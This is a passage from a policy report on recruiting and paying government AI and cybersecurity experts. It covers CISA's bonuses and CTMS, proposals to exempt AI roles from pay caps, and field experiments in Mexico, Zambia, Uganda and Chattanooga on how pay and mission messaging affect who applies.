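Since 2015, CISA and its predecessor had also paid retention bonuses of 10% to 25% of salary to people with specialised cybersecurity skills who might leave for companies. Nearly half of CISA's employees eventually received them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). Auditors found that CISA had paid $1.4 million to 348 people who did not qualify, or about $4,000 each (Cybersecurity Dive). They also identified 240 recipients in support offices, including external affairs, whose work was not directly related to cybersecurity. The UK institute's technical allowance could also go to staff it was not meant for.

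After the audit, CISA announced that it would end the bonuses by 30 September 2026 and rely on CTMS instead. More than 70% of staff in its cybersecurity division were receiving the bonuses. To join CTMS they had to compete for a place, and the regulation in force in July 2026 still barred direct transfers of existing federal employees. An engineer on the full 25% bonus would have to pass the CTMS tests and start a new three-year probation, or lose a fifth of their total pay. A person familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that CTMS was much better than the bonuses but doubted that CISA could move everyone in time.

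CISA has not abandoned CTMS. Its hiring strategy for the 2026 financial year included using CTMS more widely to recruit "at market rates" (Cybersecurity Dive). By September 2026, the agency was preparing to bring in about 250 people to rebuild its core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), but they were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). It is unclear how many will join through CTMS. In October, the agency began a yearlong review of its services while it continued to replace lost staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

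### The financial regulators' alternative

US financial regulators show that a separate pay scale can work across a whole agency. Congress began freeing bank regulators from the General Schedule in 1989 so that they could compete for staff with the industry they supervised. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices stock markets, gained the same freedom in 2002, after roughly a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000. It moved existing employees onto the new scale, so they did not have to compete for their own jobs.

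Turnover at the commission fell in the following years. Higher pay probably helped, but the dot-com collapse had also left lawyers and accountants with fewer private jobs to go to. Fees from the financial industry also offset the commission's budget, which gave it an advantage over an AI testing unit.

### Proposals for AI jobs

Two advocacy organisations want special pay arrangements for government AI experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, published in June 2026, proposes a national security pay system for AI and data science jobs, exempt from the current pay caps. The America First Policy Institute proposes a smaller exemption for "Highly Qualified AI Experts", based on a Pentagon programme that already hires and pays a limited number of experts outside the normal rules. The institute also wants to subsidise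 the Tech Force and create a part-time reserve, but neither would raise a pay cap.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Cost given |
|---|---|---|
| Pay system for AI jobs in national security | Americans for Responsible Innovation | None |
| Up to 20 AI experts hired and paid outside the normal rules | America First Policy Institute | None |
| "Critical position pay" above the usual limits for some AI jobs | America First Policy Institute | None |
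| Paying a third of each Tech Force salary | America First Policy Institute | $50 million |
| Part-time reserve for the Pentagon | America First Policy Institute | $100 million |

Twenty experts at CTMS's $380,000 ceiling would cost $7.6 million a year in salaries, about $3.7 million more than at the General Schedule cap. The $7.6 million would be trivial for the Pentagon, but it would take about three-quarters of the US testing centre's $10 million budget, so an exemption from the pay scale would be of little use there without extra money.

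The DHS cybersecurity service's record is a reason to prefer the smaller exemption. A department could copy rules that the Pentagon already uses and hire 20 people without designing new tests and job categories for thousands. A broader system might eventually help more people, but DHS took seven years to open such a system and then missed its first target by a wide margin. Congress could reduce the risk of similar delays and shortfalls by starting with one agency and letting its existing AI staff transfer directly.

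Americans for Responsible Innovation cites the Cyber Excepted Service as evidence that Congress can separate pay from the General Schedule when market conditions require it. The service is a sound legal precedent but weaker evidence that such a system attracts people. Federal News Network reports that Pentagon employees who consider joining it worry about limited career mobility and unclear pay incentives. Along with its pay proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends a reserve of experts who already hold clearances. This would address one of the delays that hurt DHS, though only for people in the reserve.

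A separate pay system for one department can also hurt others. Kiran Ahuja, then director of the Office of Personnel Management, complained in 2022 that DHS's ability to pay cybersecurity staff more put other agencies at a disadvantage. An exemption limited to national security would put the US testing centre at the same disadvantage. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so it could lose staff to the Pentagon as well as to the labs.

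### What a higher cap would buy

One objection is that no likely cap comes close to what frontier labs pay. The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at more than $500,000, well above even the $380,000 ceiling. The earlier calculation for Anthropic's lowest-paid alignment scientist, which roughly values equity at $830,000 a year, shows how much a higher government salary would help.

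| Share of paper equity the candidate counts | Gap at $197,200 | Gap at $292,000 | Gap at $380,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $152,800 | $58,000 | None |
| 10% | $235,800 | $141,000 | $53,000 |
| 50% | $567,800 | $473,000 | $385,000 |
| All | $982,800 | $888,000 | $800,000 |

A higher pay cap would make a real difference to candidates who place little value on lab shares. But for those who count even half of the shares' value, the lab's offer would still be worth more than twice the government salary.

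Supporters can reply that the government does not need to recruit the most sought-after researchers. Good engineers one tier below could do much of the model testing and network security, and the government is often competing for them with ordinary technology companies. CTMS drew thousands of applications, which gives this argument some support. But there is no data on which offers its recruits turned down, or how many would have joined on a General Schedule salary.

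The cap may not be the problem for younger engineers in this group. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* describes Maya, a fictional data science graduate with an offer of $145,000 plus equity from a mid-tier company. The Pentagon advertises its job at GS-7, for $55,000. The company's salary is $52,200 below the federal cap, so raising the cap would not help her. The government could match it only by placing her at a higher level, which is difficult on the General Schedule because she has no master's degree. A system like CTMS could place her higher based on her test results. But Maya also needs to start repaying her student loans, and after more than five weeks without a reply from the Pentagon, she takes the company's offer.

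## Field experiments on pay and mission

Governments that cannot match lab salaries often count on mission motivation, the willingness to accept lower pay because the work serves the public. Some officials also fear that high salaries would attract people who care more about money than public service. Economists have tested both ideas by randomly varying what job adverts offer and comparing who applies. They ran four of these experiments during the recruitment of community workers in Mexico, health workers in Zambia and Uganda, and police officers in Tennessee. None involved AI researchers, and few participants had a well-paid job to give up.

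### How higher pay could drive out public spirit

Suppose a government job pays $80,000 a year and a candidate could earn $100,000 elsewhere. The candidate will take the government job only if its mission is worth at least $20,000 a year to them. If the government raises its pay to $95,000, someone with the same outside offer who values the mission at only $5,000 will apply too. At any given level of ability, higher pay therefore attracts less public-spirited people. But it also attracts someone who could earn $115,000 and values the mission at $20,000, and who would not have applied before. Average public spirit among applicants could therefore rise or fall.

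Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, put this into a model. Leaving aside luck and the cost of applying, a person applies if

w + π ≥ v

Here w is the public wage, π is the value the person places on public service (M in the earlier acceptance formula), and v is what the market would pay them. If π and v are unrelated in the population, raising w lowers the average π of applicants. If public-spirited people also tend to have better outside offers, raising w can increase both the ability and the public spirit of applicants. In the model, this requires v to rise by more than a dollar for each extra dollar of π. Which case applies depends on the population, so it has to be tested with data.

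Pay might also weaken the motivation of people already in the job, an effect economists call crowding out. *When financial incentives backfire* (2020) describes an experiment in Uganda that randomly assigned health workers either to sell a treatment for child diarrhoea door to door and keep the profit, or to deliver it free. The sellers visited fewer households. Crowding out could explain this, but so could the fact that selling medicine to poor neighbours is harder and less pleasant than giving it away. The result is also weak evidence about fixed salaries, which don't pay workers for each task.

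### Mexico: a salary one-third higher

In 2011 Mexico's federal government recruited 350 agents to work in 167 of its most deprived municipalities, many of them troubled by drug cartels. The agents would look for gaps in public services and work with local authorities to fill them. Dal Bó and colleagues randomly assigned salaries to 106 recruitment sites. At 65 sites the job paid 5,000 pesos a month, about $500, and at the other 41 it paid 3,750. In all, 2,254 people took a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and motivation for public service.

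The higher salary attracted abler people. On average, applicants at the sites offering it had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test. They were also slightly more public-spirited, by 0.09 standard deviations, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary from the research network J-PAL. This goes against the fear that higher pay deters public-spirited applicants.

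Higher pay also helped the government fill its posts. The share of selected candidates who took the job rose from 42.9% at 3,750 pesos to 58% at 5,000 pesos. Part of the increase came from recruiters reaching more of the higher-salary candidates when they called three to four weeks after the exam. Each extra ten kilometres from home cut acceptance by 2.7 percentage points at the lower salary, but by almost nothing at the higher one.

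The motivation scores come from a questionnaire people filled in while applying for a job, so some probably exaggerated. This would distort the comparison only if people exaggerated more at the high-salary sites, and Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that they did. The researchers did not follow recruits into the job, so the experiment cannot show whether the abler applicants worked better or stayed longer. Most applicants were not being asked to take a large pay cut, since only 14% had a job when they applied and their previous pay averaged 4,276 pesos, between the two salaries on offer.

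### Zambia: a career or a community

Zambia's health ministry created a civil-service job in 2010, the community health assistant, to replace informal workers and volunteers in remote areas. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, tested two recruitment posters for the job across 48 districts. In half the districts the poster promoted the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer later, and in the other half it promoted serving one's family and neighbours. Neither poster mentioned pay, which was $290 a month for all the assistants, compared with $530 for a new nurse.

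The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results. They also scored slightly lower on prosociality, or concern for others, averaging 2.34 compared with 2.51, though that difference could be due to chance. Ashraf and colleagues measured prosociality by asking applicants whether they expected to stay in the community and how far they saw its interests as their own.

The gap in prosociality appeared only among weaker applicants. Those with the best exam results were about equally prosocial in both groups, which fits the theory that an able person with good prospects elsewhere will apply for a modest public job only if they care about the work. Local selection panels had about seven applicants for each position and favoured the ablest. The people they chose from the career-poster districts had higher exam scores than those chosen from the other districts, 27.2 compared with 25.6,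 and the same average prosociality, 2.55.

All the recruits then trained together for a year and heard the same information about promotion. To check that this had evened out their expectations, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards listing the benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career-poster districts put 38% more beans on a good future career. After training, the two groups divided their beans almost identically. Later differences in performance should therefore come mainly from who joined, not from what they expected to gain.

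Over 18 months, the career-poster recruits each made 94 more household visits than the other recruits, who averaged 319. In their districts, births in health centres rose by 30% relative to the other districts. The share of underweight children was about five percentage points lower than the 21% in the other districts, although this estimate is less certain. The traits the researchers measured explained only 44% of the difference in visits, so the career poster also attracted people with useful qualities that exams and questionnaires missed.

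The slides *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality* report on a health services trial of recruitment changes, community monitoring and financial incentives. Monitoring and financial incentives mattered, but the recruitment changes made little difference.

### Uganda: what a high figure tells applicants

The clearest evidence for the opposite fear comes from Uganda, where the charity BRAC recruits women as part-time health promoters. They visit homes, give health advice, check on pregnant women, and earn money by selling soap, medicine and household goods. Their monthly income ranged from 7,000 Ugandan shillings (about $2) to 200,000 (about $59).

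Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, advertised the same job in three ways. Depending on the village, the leaflet listed monthly pay of at least 7,000 shillings, up to 30,000 or up to 200,000. All three were true because earnings in the job varied.

In one part of the experiment, 6,845 women read a leaflet and answered questions about the job. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, about 47% of those who saw the highest earnings figure thought the job put earning money ahead of goals such as community health, compared with 40% of the comparison group. In the other part, 4,863 women could apply for the job. The highest figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy and the lowest about two, but women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw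 the highest figure.

The women recruited with the highest figure also did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. Within two years about a third of them had quit, compared with about a fifth of those recruited with the lowest figure. Deserranno concludes that the high figure put off the most socially motivated women, who stay longer and perform better. BRAC responded by playing down the earnings in its recruitment and stressing the voluntary side of the role.

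Disappointment may also explain the departures, since some women joined hoping for 200,000 shillings and earned a fraction of it. Ashraf and colleagues interpret the Ugandan result partly this way, citing a dropout rate 14 percentage points higher among promoters who earned less than they expected. Nobody in the experiment received a higher salary, so it is better evidence against advertising unlikely earnings than against paying people well.

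### Chattanooga: "Are you ready to serve?"

In a survey of 1,194 serving US police officers, the top reason for taking the job was helping people in the community. Most police departments appeal to that motive when they recruit. Elizabeth Linos, who studies public-sector hiring, tested this appeal in Chattanooga, Tennessee, by sending people a postcard that stressed either service, impact, the challenge of the job or its career benefits. A control group got no postcard.

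The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) reports that 0.21% of people in the control group applied. The service postcard produced a rate of 0.32%, which was not reliably better than sending nothing. The challenge and career messages roughly tripled the control group's rate without visible loss in applicant quality, and more than quadrupled the rate among people of colour.

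The survey of officers was a poor guide because it covered only people who had already joined. People already know that the police serve the public, so those who find this attractive have probably considered the job without being sent a postcard. The Harvard People Lab's guide, *Evidence-based strategies for hiring a strong and diverse workforce* (2022), makes the similar point that appeals to service keep reaching the same kind of candidate.

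Few of these applicants would have become police officers. *Nudging Diversity* (Linos, 2021) divides recruitment into applying, passing the assessment, accepting the job, performing well and staying. The postcards show what gets people to apply, but a message that triples applications might not triple the number of good officers five years later.

### Why the results differ

| Place | What varied | Who applied | Performance | Retention |
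|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Salary | Abler and slightly more public-spirited people at higher pay | Not studied | Not studied |
| Zambia | Career or community poster | Abler people with the career poster | 29% more visits by career-poster recruits | No difference after 18 months |
| Uganda | Advertised earnings | More people, but fewer health volunteers, at the highest figure | Worse at the highest figure | Worse at the highest figure |
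| Chattanooga | Message on a postcard | About three times as many with challenge or career messages | No result given | No result given |

The results from Mexico and Uganda seem to conflict because pay signaled different things about the two jobs. In Uganda, a BRAC promoter is partly a health worker and partly a saleswoman, and a woman who knew little about the role could reasonably take a high pay figure as a sign that the job was mostly sales. The Mexican job was clearly public work at either salary. The pay figures also differed far more in Uganda, where the highest was nearly 29 times the lowest.

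The employers also differed in how selective they could be. The Zambian panels had several candidates and could see their exam results, so they could pick able people who also cared about their community. BRAC's recruiters usually had two or three women to choose from, so a change in who applied was more likely to affect who was hired.

Higher pay therefore need not drive out public spirit, as long as the job's purpose is clear and the employer can recognise good candidates. The evidence that mission can replace salary is much weaker. The service message in Chattanooga brought in few extra applicants, if any. In Mexico, more than half of the people selected at the lower salary never took the job, even though they had applied for public work in poor communities and sat a three-hour exam.

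Motivation at the time of hiring also does not guarantee good work later. In *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of pay on who applied from its effect on effort among Rwandan teachers. They advertised performance pay in some areas and fixed wages in others. Once the teachers had started, they unexpectedly reassigned the contracts by school, so some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage received performance pay. By the second year, performance pay had improved results by 0.16 standard deviations through greater effort alone. If the money weakened the teachers' own motivation, the incentive more than made up for it.

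Retention is the hardest outcome to judge. In Zambia 18% of recruits had stopped reporting visits by the end of the study, and the rate did not differ by recruitment poster. But anyone who left in the first year would have owed the government a month's wages for each remaining month of that year, and recruits could not apply for higher posts for two years, so ambitious recruits had little opportunity to move on. Even by 2019, after these restrictions had ended, only five of the original 307 had applied for the training that leads to a higher post.

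### What AI researchers say they want

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports a survey of recent AI PhD graduates of leading US universities. Between 64% and 70% called each of four things extremely important in a job: room to grow, good colleagues and culture, interesting technical problems, and the freedom to pursue their own research. Salary and social impact were each extremely important to about half.

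These researchers ranked government below universities, companies and non-profits for growth, colleagues and research freedom, the things they valued most. They found its social impact fairly attractive, but only 31% would consider a government job, compared with 68% for a large company. This suggests that an agency could gain as much from giving researchers freedom and strong colleagues as from talking about public service. Part of the problem may be that agencies rarely contact them. Fewer than one in five respondents had ever heard from a recruiter for a government or non-profit job.

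US citizens, the only people most federal agencies can hire, were more likely than foreign graduates to consider government. When they chose their first job after the doctorate, 42% counted social impact among their main considerations and 41% counted salary. Among foreign graduates working in the United States, 61% counted salary.

Only 254 people, 11% of those contacted, answered the survey, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020, before lab pay reached its present level. Aiken and colleagues also did not ask how much salary respondents would give up for better colleagues or a greater social impact. A respondent who sincerely called impact extremely important might still have refused to give up $150,000 a year for it.

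### Lab salaries and lab missions

The higher salary in the Mexican government's experiment was a third above the lower one. The same increase on the US federal cap of $197,200 would bring it to about $263,000, which is $87,000 below the lowest salary for Anthropic's alignment science post and comes without shares. Even the lower Mexican salary was more than what about 65% of local people earned. In Zambia, just over half of those qualified to apply had no paid work, and most applicants were farmers. These experiments show how people choose when a public job is one of the better ones available. A frontier researcher faces nearly the opposite choice, and nobody can safely extend the Mexican results to a pay gap several times as large as the one tested there.

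Better pay is probably less likely to attract the wrong people to government AI jobs than to health promoter jobs in Uganda. A researcher who takes $263,000 from a government when a lab offers $350,000 and shares is unlikely to be motivated mainly by money. The same is true of the UK institute's researchers, who earn far less than they would at a lab, even with the technical allowance.

Ashraf and colleagues expect their result to hold where people know that the job does social good, selectors can judge ability, and other employers reward ability more than the public job does. They expect it to be stronger where private companies reward able people highly, as frontier labs do. The UK institute also has a good chance of spotting talent because it uses research interviews and technical tests, while an agency that leaves selection to general HR staff may lose much of the benefit.

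But their model assumes that the alternative to public service has no mission of its own. For Zambian applicants, the alternative was usually farming or small trade, whereas AI labs have missions. The most able people who care about safety may therefore choose a lab, and those who join a government will not necessarily be the most committed. They are more likely to be people who think they can do something there that they couldn't do at a lab. Geoffrey Irving, for example, joined the UK institute partly because government had so few senior researchers.

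An advert that only invites AI researchers to serve the public could therefore fail for the same reason as the postcard in Chattanooga. An advert that describes testing several companies' unreleased models, or briefing a prime minister, gives them new information. An appeal based only on the gravest dangers may also interest only some researchers. A University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, described in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, suggests that most are not worried that AI threatens humanity's existence. Some of them may still care about cyberattacks or fraud, which government testers also work on.

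Advertising career benefits is also promising, but those benefits can lie inside or outside government. The Zambian poster advertised promotion within the health service, so the government kept the benefit of its training when a recruit moved up. The US Tech Force advertises contacts with companies that may hire its recruits afterwards. Ashraf and colleagues warn that attracting people who expect to move on is a bigger drawback where an employer needs them to stay in their original post. This applies to a testing unit that needs several years of experience with each lab's models.

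Agencies could test such messages themselves, but the pool of researchers is small. Aiken and colleagues identified nearly 3,500 people who completed AI doctorates at top US universities between 2014 and 2018. If an agency sent half of them a service message and half a career message, and they responded at the Chattanooga rates, it would get about six applications from one group and eleven from the other. It would need many more applications to learn which message brought in better researchers or which recruits stayed.
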